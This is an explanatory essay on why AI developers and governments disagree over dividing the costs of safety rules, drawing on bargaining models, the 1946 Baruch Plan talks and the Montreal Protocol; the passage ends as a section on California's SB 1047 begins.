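# Who bears the cost: distributional conflict in negotiations over AI safety rules

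## Why a rule that would benefit everyone can still be refused

Distributional conflict is disagreement over how to divide a rule's costs and gains among parties who might all prefer some rule to none. In AI governance, it arises over safety rules, which are binding or voluntary limits, tests, reports and delays meant to reduce serious harm from AI. Two companies may both believe that a common testing rule would make them safer but fail to agree on one, because one version would delay the first company's next release and another would delay the second's. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades in trade talks, arms control and budget crises, and most of the ideas that follow come from their work.

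### The parties and their stakes

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest capability so far. A rule that lowers the chance of a disaster protects them along with everyone else, and a disaster would probably end their business too. They weigh that protection against the money and, above all, the time that tests and reports take. A month's wait for outside testing matters far more to a company whose nearest rival is five weeks behind than to one whose nearest rival is a year behind.

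Even the benefit of a rule can be split unevenly between a leader, the party ahead in capability, and a follower, the party trying to catch up. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) formally models a race to build AI as capable as people in all areas. In the model, V is the value of the finished technology, S is the follower's share of it, π is the probability that the technology is safe, D is the damage each company suffers if it is not, and I is the leader's investment. The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. More safety research before release raises π. If V is 100, D is 50 and S is 0.2, raising π from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth 13 to the leader and 7 to the follower. Each gains 5 from the lower expected damage, but the leader gains 8 from its share of the technology's value while the follower gains 2.

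Smaller developers train less capable models or adapt other companies' models to a trade such as law or medicine. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a reporting duty that a large company hardly notices can strain a small one's budget. These firms therefore care about the coverage threshold, the level of computing power, spending or revenue above which a rule applies, and about which companies in the production chain must comply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a "generalist" that builds a technology and a "specialist" that adapts it. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then brings the technology to some level of safety and the specialist may raise it further, each at a cost that grows with the square of the improvement it makes. A minimum standard can backfire in this model, but a well-chosen one makes the product safer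 and leaves both companies better off, so a safety rule need not hurt any of the firms it covers.

Chip makers sell to all of these companies and benefit from selling more chips overall. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia took $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 93% of its sales. It had also committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, with $203 billion due in the following financial year. A rule that slowed purchases of computing power would leave Nvidia still bound by those commitments. Nvidia already assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its outlook, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported, so keeping limits on sales there would not hurt its forecast, while removing them would bring in new revenue.

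National governments want protection from accidents and misuse, but they also want tax revenue, military advantage and strong domestic companies. A government with no domestic frontier developer shares the danger but bears little of the cost that a rule imposes on the industry. Regional governments, such as California's, also want to keep their power to make rules.

### Terms, cheating and doubt

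Parties with such different stakes may disagree over the terms of a rule. They may also accept the terms but fear that others will cheat, or doubt that the danger is large enough to justify any burden. In each case there is no rule, so the outcomes look the same from outside, but the remedies differ.

In a standard model of disagreement over terms, two players want to act together but prefer different ways of doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* applies this model to AI developers. It calls the model "Bach or Stravinsky", after two people who would rather go to either concert together than go alone, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. For example, two developers might be choosing between two testing standards, each close to what one of them already does. Each developer gets a payoff of 3 if both adopt its preferred standard,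 2 if both adopt the other's, and 0 if they adopt different ones.

Suppose the two choose at the same time. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each insists on its own standard with probability 3/5 and otherwise yields. Insisting then has an expected value of 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 and yielding has an expected value of 2 × 3/5 = 1.2, so neither gains by changing how often it insists. They end up with different standards 52% of the time, and each can expect 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get if both adopted the standard it likes less.

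Agreement is easier when one developer chooses first. A developer that sees its rival's choice will match it, because neither gains anything if their choices differ. A developer that can commit to a choice in advance has the same advantage as one that moves first. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore regards coordination as close to assured only where one developer is clearly ahead. A tight race resembles a game in which both choose at once. When companies release one model after another, each has a reason to refuse agreement in one round in the hope of better terms in the next.

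Such disputes are common outside AI. Krasner (1991) found in *Global Communications and National Power* that governments negotiating over broadcasting, radio spectrum and telecommunications mostly disagreed about which of several efficient arrangements to choose, and that their interests and relative power explained the outcomes. In a pure dispute of this sort, nobody needs to police the result because, as Morrow (1994) points out in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, players who have settled on one option lose by leaving it.

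Fear of cheating is a different problem, a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does best if it races while the other slows down, but both do worse if both race than if both slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies this with two firms that choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero for a pause to one for a full race. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or public institutions, rises at a steady rate somewhere between those two speeds. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as that firm moves further past it. Faster safety progress and a higher risk both favour a slow pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh with the same set-up, a slow pace is harder to sustain when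 firms can hide their capabilities. Inspection helps with hidden capabilities, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement over which firm should slow down more.

Parties that doubt the danger have less reason to make any deal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, low risk sustains a perpetual race and high risk rules it out, so two firms that estimate the risk differently may disagree about whether there is anything to negotiate. Experiments on climate change show how badly cooperation can suffer even when everyone accepts the danger, if nobody knows where it begins. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 people into groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money.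 Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

Of the groups that knew the exact threshold, 90% paid in at least $120, the threshold's expected value in both conditions, compared with 30% of the uncertain groups. Some uncertain groups received a warning halfway through the game that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 barely helped, with 40% of groups paying in enough. When the range was $108 to $132, 70% did, although with only ten groups in each condition the improvement on 30% was not statistically significant. The players came from one university campus and risked small sums. However, Hurlstone and colleagues review an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg that found a larger gap, with 80% of groups succeeding when they knew the threshold was 150 and none succeeding when they knew only that it lay between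 140 and 160. If AI developers resemble these players at all, evidence that a danger exists will influence them much less than evidence of where it starts.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that negotiators who cannot tell which arrangement will favour them have little to fight over, but can all still see the value of avoiding a catastrophe. On this view, a rule is easiest to settle early, before the parties know who will be ahead, though at that stage they may also know less about the danger. Morrow similarly concludes from a formal model that problems of distribution and information interfere with each other, and that an arrangement can deal successfully with one but not both. A party that shares what it knows about a risk may also be arguing for the rule that suits it, so the others have reason to discount what it says.

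### A bargain in numbers

Suppose two companies, a leader and a follower, agree about the danger and trust each other to comply, so they dispute only the terms. Each company's outside option, which is what it gets without an agreement, is worth zero. A proposed rule would benefit each company by 10 through lower risk. The leader would lose 4 because it already runs most of the tests, while the follower would lose 13 because the delay falls in the months when it hoped to catch up. The leader would end up 6 better off and the follower 3 worse off, so the follower refuses even though the two together would gain 3.

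| | Leader | Follower | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of the rule | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Net result | +6 | −3 | +3 |

A side payment can make the rule acceptable to both parties. It can be money, technology, an exemption or any other concession that brings a reluctant party to accept. The follower needs at least 3, and the leader will give up to 6. Payments between those limits form the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both parties prefer to their outside options. At 3 the leader keeps the whole joint gain, and at 6 the follower gets it, so the two can still disagree about the size of the payment even when both would benefit from a deal.

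The range also depends on what each side expects to get without the rule. If the follower expected 2 from an unrestricted race, it would ask for at least 5. If it expected 4, it would ask for 7, the leader would decline, and the range would be empty, even though the rule itself had not changed.

The leader can compensate the follower with easier terms instead of cash, which a company would find awkward to hand to a competitor. Suppose the rule gives the follower an extra year to comply. Its cost falls from 13 to 8, and because some risk remains during that year, the benefit to each company falls from 10 to 9. The follower now gains 1 and the leader 5. The leader has given up 1 to provide something worth 4 to the follower. An exemption for companies below a coverage threshold can work in the same way. But a concession fails if it removes too much of the safety benefit. If the extra year had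 cut the benefit to 5 each, the follower would still lose 3 and the leader would gain only 1, so the follower would refuse even the weakened rule.

### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly every attempt at international cooperation involves a coordination problem followed by a cheating problem. There are always many ways to write a treaty, so the parties must first bargain over which one to adopt and then enforce it. Scholars of international relations used to ask which of the two problems a given case involved.

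His model has two states and two possible deals, one better for each. In the bargaining phase each state holds out until one of them gives in. In the enforcement phase they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they have chosen, and if either detects the other cheating, cooperation ends for good. Let z be what the first state earns per unit of time under the deal, with 1 − z going to the second. Let a be what a state earns while it cheats unnoticed, c what each state loses per unit of time without cooperation, and Δ the time that passes before the victim notices and responds. The discount rate r measures how quickly future gains lose value in a state's eyes, so a small r means that the state cares a great deal about the distant future. The first state keeps the deal as long as

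rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)],

and the second state faces the same condition with 1 − z in place of z.

The condition is easier to meet when detection is quick, the parties take a long view of the future, and the division is even. With a = 2 and c = 1, an equal split holds for any rΔ up to 0.69, while a split of 80 to 20 holds only up to 0.51, because the party with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports the point about a long view, since in that paper too a lower discount rate favours a slow pace over a race.

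Fearon adds a point about the earlier phase, when the parties bargain over terms. If a deal will last, the difference between good and bad terms will last too, so a party that values the future highly has more to gain by holding out for good ones. It also loses less by waiting, since an agreement next year is worth almost as much to it as one today. The same long future that makes a deal enforceable therefore also delays agreement. If neither side expects any deal to hold, however, neither has a reason to bargain seriously. Fear of cheating can thus prevent talks and leave no record of a dispute over terms, which is why Fearon warns against judging the importance of cheating only from negotiations that took place.

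### The contest of waiting

Holding out can be illustrated with two companies that disagree over which of two versions of a rule to adopt. Both value a gain next year as highly as a gain today. Each company loses 1 for every month without a rule, and getting its preferred version instead of the other's is worth 12 to it. Neither knows when the other will give in.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to wait another month for its rival to concede. Waiting costs it 1, and the expected benefit is the prize of 12 multiplied by the chance that the rival concedes in that month. The company will wait if that chance is above one in twelve and should concede at once if it is below. Both companies are therefore willing to leave the timing of their concessions to chance only if each concedes at a rate of exactly 1/12 a month. Their combined rate is then 1/6 a month, so the expected delay is six months.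 Doubling the prize to 24 halves each company's rate to 1/24 and doubles the expected delay to a year.

Each company has an even chance of winning 12, worth 6 on average, but expects to lose 6 to the delay, so on average neither does better than if it had surrendered immediately. The delay can also last well beyond six months. In about one contest in seven, the companies are still deadlocked after a year.

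In Fearon's model, states take longer to agree when they discount the future less. If the better deal gives the first state x and the worse one gives it y, the two states lose c₁ and c₂ per unit of time without an agreement, and r is the discount rate, then the expected delay is (x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]). In one of Fearon's illustrations, x is 1, y is 0, each state loses 5 per unit of time, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The average delay is one year, and the states agree within that year about 63% of the time. With a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives an average delay of two years.

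Fearon also considers states that know how much they lose from delay but not how much the other side loses. Those that lose less hold out longer and tend to get the terms they want, so bargaining power can be defined precisely as losing less than the other side while there is no agreement. Holding out is then evidence of low losses, because a state with high losses could not keep it up for long.

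The contest entered the study of politics through economic policy. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) models a country that must end a ruinous deficit. Every group wants the others to pay the new taxes, so nothing happens until one group gives in and bears more than its share. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) explains that the delay in this model would disappear if the groups divided the burden equally, because none would gain by waiting. It would also disappear if each group knew the others' costs, because the weakest would see that it was going to lose and would concede immediately.

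They then examined a large sample of countries and found that governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, just after taking office, and when the opposition had few means of blocking them. The crisis result is consistent with the arithmetic above, where a delay that costs each side 2 a month instead of 1 should last three months instead of six. They warn of reverse causality, because a country without a crisis has nothing to stabilise. They also found at best a weak effect from outside pressure, such as International Monetary Fund lending programmes.

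Trade and arms talks illustrate the same pattern more than they test it. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Fearon argues that poor inspection was not the only reason the United States refused to limit its arms in the early Cold War. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the United States to outlast the Soviet Union. He wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that America's greater military potential gave it "maximum bargaining power".

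Fearon acknowledges that the model is limited by allowing only two deals. If the parties can choose any compromise between those two and each knows how much the other loses from delay, standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement. If those losses are hidden, the theory gives no single prediction, and long stand-offs remain possible. How well the model describes a dispute over AI rules therefore depends on whether the parties can find intermediate terms and how much each knows about the other's losses from delay.

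### Why side payments often fail

In the earlier example, the leader and the follower could agree to the rule with a payment of between 3 and 6 because both knew how much the follower would lose by complying. Suppose instead that some followers would lose 13 and others only 8, and that only the follower knows its own loss. A follower that would lose 8 has a net gain of 2 from the rule and would accept it unpaid, but it has an incentive to claim that it would lose 13 so that it gets paid.

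The leader can offer 3 to any follower that asks and keep 3 for certain. Or it can offer nothing, and keep 6 if the follower's costs are low but get no agreement if they are high. If the leader believes that fewer than half of all followers have high costs, offering nothing leaves it with more on average. A follower that really would lose 13 then rejects a rule that would have left the two companies together 3 better off. Both companies have acted reasonably, and stating the loss honestly would not have helped the follower, because the leader cannot tell an honest claim from a false one.

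Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, models negotiations in which some states would be left in a weaker position if they adapted to an agreement that later broke down. Each state alone knows whether it is vulnerable in this way. A state that is not vulnerable will claim to be, hoping to collect compensation from another state like itself or to avoid paying a vulnerable one. This holds even when the joint gain would easily cover everyone's losses. Sometimes the more vulnerable state ends up paying the less vulnerable one. A state could make its claim credible through an act that burdened vulnerable states only slightly but others heavily, though Urpelainen doubts that such acts are often available.

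One of his cases involves technology as a form of payment. France and West Germany tried between 1983 and 1985 to agree on a joint fighter aircraft. The French feared that West Germany would learn enough from the project to sell fighters abroad on its own, and they would not accept an equal partnership without a substantial payment. Shared technology permanently improves the recipient's outside option, so the party that shares it may face a stronger rival at the next negotiation. Rival AI companies would face this problem early. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* lists matters that a deal between them must settle, including how to share intellectual property and the gains from joint work, a legal form that discloses no competitive secrets before signature, and a way for each side to verify the other's compliance. Violations are easier to see when there are few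 companies, but each deal still has its own negotiation and verification costs.

Payments can also fail because of when they are made. Alesina and colleagues note that foreign aid may delay a reform if it reaches every group in the dispute, because it makes the deadlock easier to bear, while aid that strengthens one group can end the deadlock sooner. By the same reasoning, a subsidy for safety work that companies receive whether or not they agree on a rule would make it easier for them to hold out.

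Even where everyone knows the losses, the losers may have little reason to trust a promise of compensation. Under the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, private parties with clear property rights and costless bargaining will reach an efficient deal, whoever holds the rights at the start. In a political version, those in power would adopt the policies that produce the largest total gain and compensate the losers out of it. Daron Acemoglu's 2003 article *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* explains why this often does not happen. Courts can enforce contracts between private parties, but no court can reliably bind those who control the state, so a ruler who promises compensation next year can withdraw the promise once the losers have given in. The losers foresee this and resist the policy now. A company that offers a rival a share of tomorrow's profits for slowing down today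 has a similar problem if its lead will by then be too large for the rival to make it pay.

The laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the argument. Participants with more ways to commit reached better outcomes overall, even when only some of them could commit and when doing so meant giving up political power. This favours concessions that take effect at the same time as the burden, such as an exemption in the text of a law or a later starting date, over promises of future money or access. Such concessions are safer than promises, but the legislature that grants an exemption can also repeal it.

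## Atomic energy in 1946 and ozone in 1987: two earlier bargains over a dangerous technology

The parties to a bargain cannot always make their concessions at the same time. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs as the last step in a process beginning with international control of uranium. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first, and the two never agreed. In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the agreement.

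### The American offer and the Soviet reply

The United Nations set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The first detailed American plan came in March from a group led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. The authority would have spread its plants among countries so that no state would hold most of them if the system collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The plan's drafters estimated that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, which would give the other members time to go to war (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*).

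President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to negotiate. Baruch kept most of the March plan, but he left more of the mining to private companies and added penalties for violations. In a speech to the commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its technical knowledge once a system of control was working and penalties were in place. But one of the authority's first tasks would be to find out how much uranium and thorium every country had. Baruch said that control would come into effect in stages, but he did not say at which stage the United States would give up its bombs.

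The main American argument for this order was military. Wu reports that Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would be stronger.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Members would destroy their stocks within three months and punish violators under their own national laws. One committee would then consider how to share scientific information, and another how to ensure compliance. Only the United States had any bombs, so only it would have to destroy them. In August, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said that the Americans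 greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Wu notes that the Soviet side recognised that, once the ban was in force, nothing guaranteed a second agreement on control.

### Why the order of steps mattered

On paper, both plans ended with no atomic weapons and some form of international supervision, but they differed in which country would be vulnerable during the transition.

| | Control first (American plan) | Prohibition first (Soviet plan) |
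|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The Soviet Union reveals its uranium deposits and admits inspectors | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Advantage that remains | American bombs and working bomb factories | The Soviet army and a Soviet atomic programme that nobody inspects |
| If the process stops halfway | The United States has learnt Soviet secrets and kept its bombs | The United States has lost its bombs and the Soviet Union has accepted no controls |

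Suppose each side values the finished agreement at 10. If the process breaks down halfway, the side that conceded first loses 20 and the other gains 5. The side that concedes first will accept only if it thinks completion is more than two-thirds likely, while the other will accept whatever the odds. Reversing the order reverses their positions, so two governments that want the same final agreement can each reject the order the other proposes.

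Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made this criticism of his own government's plan. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could abandon the process after the early stages and lose little.

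Trading small concessions step by step would have been the natural compromise, but the two sides' concessions were hard to match. The Americans would still know how to build a bomb after destroying one, while the Soviet Union could not make a uranium mine secret again once foreign inspectors had seen it. The Soviet Union also feared that inspectors would identify targets for an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

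The Americans also avoided saying what the steps would be. According to Wu, Lilienthal's advisers resisted adding a section on stages to the March plan because they thought it would imply distrust, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible. The advisers finally wrote a general section that let the President decide when to stop making bombs. In 1947 the commission could not agree on what "destruction" of a weapon meant. The Americans cared most about who would control the nuclear fuel taken from dismantled bombs, but the Soviet delegate would not discuss the fuel separately from the destruction of the weapons.

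### The veto and the vote

Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five great powers agreed. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for breaking the atomic treaty. The United States had supported the veto when governments drafted the Charter, because it did not want others to send American forces into action without its consent. The veto mattered to the Soviet Union because the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international atomic authority to be American in practice.

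Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought that Baruch would gain little by winning his fight over the veto, because a serious violation would destroy the treaty and the other members could then go to war whatever the voting rule was. There was also some room for compromise. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that on the day of the vote Gromyko accepted majority decisions in routine inspection work. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the talks Wu cites, believed that the Americans could have used this Soviet position to move the argument from the veto to the control agency's powers, a much less sensitive subject.

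Baruch pressed for a vote instead. On 30 December 1946 ten members of the commission approved a report based on his plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and in March 1947 the council sent it back for more work. Talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Whether either side wanted a deal

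The dispute over which steps should come first may have caused the talks to fail, or it may only have given both governments a respectable reason to refuse. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, calls the talks "a debate in name only". It reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection.

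Soviet cables support the same conclusion. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes how Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies in November 1946, after his foreign minister, Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving out international control. Holloway thinks Stalin mainly wanted a coherent alternative with which to criticise the Americans, rather than a compromise. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

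Zaidi and Dafoe find that Baruch and his colleagues regarded their plan as the most that the United States could safely offer. They preferred failure to further concessions because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed only four. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium, so few others could judge his estimate. American negotiators had therefore greatly overvalued their alternative to a deal, which was to keep the monopoly. A better forecast might have made them more flexible, though it would not have changed Stalin's mind.

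Fear of cheating is another possible explanation. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that neither state could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat, according to a Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. Fearon's model suggests that such a fear could have kept both from bargaining seriously. The order of steps clearly gave the two states unequal advantages, but the records do not show that a fairer order would have produced a treaty.

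Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes and that better policymaking alone would not have prevented it. They think agreement would have required very different conditions, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position or two countries with equal military power. Equal power would have helped with the problem of who had to act first, because each side could have given up the same thing at the same time.

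Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons for AI and other powerful technologies are mostly about politics. Fear of a technology can turn a radical proposal into official policy, but support for the proposal may be shallow. In the United States, news of Soviet atomic spies in early 1946 quickly weakened it. Secrecy gives power to the few officials who control information. Governments may also choose negotiators for domestic reasons, as the United States chose Baruch, and those negotiators may have little interest in a compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

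### The companies behind the ozone problem

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-flammable chemicals once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. A few large companies made most CFCs. DuPont, in the United States, made about a quarter of the world's supply, and its main European rivals included ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany.

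In the early 1980s, each side in the ozone negotiations proposed the rule that would cost it least. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and together with Canada and the Nordic countries it proposed a worldwide ban. The European Community had limited its own production capacity and had partly idle factories, so it proposed a worldwide limit on capacity. The dispute resembled a game of Bach or Stravinsky, since each side wanted its own existing policy to become the worldwide rule.

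The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 replaced both proposals with a common timetable. Industrial countries would hold their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from the middle of 1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below it from 1998. The treaty also settled several smaller disputes by granting exceptions. European Community members could meet their consumption limits jointly, and the Soviet Union could include factories it was already building in its 1986 level.

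### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont opposed new limits on CFCs for a decade. In 1980 it helped found an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. In September 1986 the alliance and then DuPont announced that they would support international limits. DuPont still rejected a complete phase-out, and its chairman repeated that refusal to three senators in early March 1988. Less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

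New scientific evidence explains the second change better than the first. In 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, but scientists were still arguing about its cause when DuPont accepted limits in 1986. The strongest evidence against CFCs came from research flights in August and September 1987. On 15 March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere, and DuPont made its announcement nine days later.

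Another explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. It had studied them in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, because substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs and customers had no reason to switch. In 1986 it said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont used regulation to move its customers from a cheap commodity to more profitable products. The argument is plausible, though in 1986 DuPont had no finished substitutes for most uses and would have to invest heavily before it could sell any.

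Fear of uneven national rules best fits the timing of the first change. A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had forced the American government to decide by late 1987 whether to restrict CFCs further. A rule in the United States alone would have hurt DuPont while ICI and Atochem continued to sell freely, much as the 1978 ban on CFC spray cans had restricted American producers but not most European ones. DuPont's alternative to an international treaty had changed from no regulation to regulation only at home, which was worse for it than a treaty. The prospect of selling substitutes then made the treaty less costly, and the 1988 findings made a partial cut hard to defend.

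### Money for poorer countries and trade limits for outsiders

Poorer countries had contributed little to ozone depletion and wanted cheap refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year delay their obligations by ten years. China and India found this insufficient and stayed out. Each had so many people that its use of the chemicals could have cancelled much of the industrial countries' cuts.

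In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed that industrial countries would end CFC production by 2000. They also created the Multilateral Fund, with a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993 that would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays the extra costs of switching away from the controlled chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

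Promises of compensation are often hard to believe, and the London terms dealt with this in two ways. Donors and recipients have seven seats each on the fund's committee, and a contested decision needs a majority within each group. The amended treaty also states that poorer countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on whether the money and technology arrive, so if the donors stopped paying, the recipients would have a recognised reason to slow their compliance.

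The treaty also put pressure on countries that stayed out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The treaty provided for similar bans on imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member that wanted to export these goods would therefore lose customers as more of its trading partners joined.

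### Barrett's account of why the terms enforced themselves

No court or police force can make a sovereign state keep a treaty, so in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) the economist Scott Barrett looks for treaties that are self-enforcing. In such a treaty, no member gains by leaving, no outsider gains by staying out, and members are willing to carry out the punishments they threaten. He argues that trade restrictions gave the Montreal Protocol these properties.

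Suppose, for example, that there are ten identical countries. Complying costs each one 3 more than it gains from its own reductions. Members do not trade with non-members, and each broken trading relationship costs both countries 1. If only three others have joined, a country loses 9 by joining (3 from compliance and 6 from lost trade) and 3 by staying out, so it will stay out. If seven others have joined, it loses 5 by joining and 7 by staying out, so it will join. The tipping point is six other members, at which a country loses 6 either way.

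The treaty's other terms helped membership pass such a tipping point. The treaty would take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so early members did not risk being bound almost alone. Compensation also lowers the tipping point. If a fund covers the compliance cost of 3 in the example, a country will join once five others have joined.

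Barrett also explains why the threat to restrict trade was believable. Governments often hesitate to impose sanctions because they lose trade themselves, but here members had their own reasons to keep out non-members' goods. Without restrictions, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, which would have hurt members' industries and undone part of the benefit to the ozone layer.

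The treaty also had an unusually easy starting point. Barrett cites American government estimates that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. Good design helped bring in other countries, but the largest economy did not have to act against its own interests. In 1946, by contrast, neither power thought it would gain by disarming alone.

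### Differences that matter for AI

AI developers have no close equivalent of the substitutes that DuPont hoped to sell. A safer model is usually the same kind of product after more testing, which takes time, and a pause leaves a company with nothing new to offer its customers. Still, a developer whose safety work was well ahead could gain from a standard that its rivals would find expensive to meet, especially if it expected strict rules at home anyway.

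Frontier developers are few, as CFC producers were, which should make bargaining easier. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that newcomers can enter AI more easily than they could nuclear technology, and that private companies rather than governments lead the work. A treaty among today's leaders might therefore have to attract or restrain many later entrants. The Montreal terms suggest using trade limits and payments, and countries without frontier developers already ask for a share of AI's benefits. Trade limits work only if members control something that outsiders need and cannot soon make themselves.

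Compliance with the ozone treaty is fairly easy to check because the chemicals collect in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. AI training leaves no comparable trace in the air, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that a country acting alone can detect a rival's nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than the rival's progress in AI. They also note that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which a larger lead in AI stops being useful. A government negotiating over AI, as in talks between Washington and Beijing, may therefore fear a small hidden violation more than one negotiating over ozone would.

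The largest difference between ozone and AI may be how fast the technology changes. CFCs stayed the same while governments negotiated, and the protocol let members tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote without ratifying a new treaty. Even so, they took about three years to go from agreeing on a 50% cut to agreeing on a full phase-out. The protocol could give poorer countries a ten-year delay because they used so little of the chemicals at the start. In AI, a country that started behind could use ten extra years to train many generations of models and overtake the leader before its own obligations began.

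## California and New York: developers bargain over who is covered, 2024 to 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so American developers have done much of their bargaining over safety rules in state legislatures. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53.

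### What SB 1047 required

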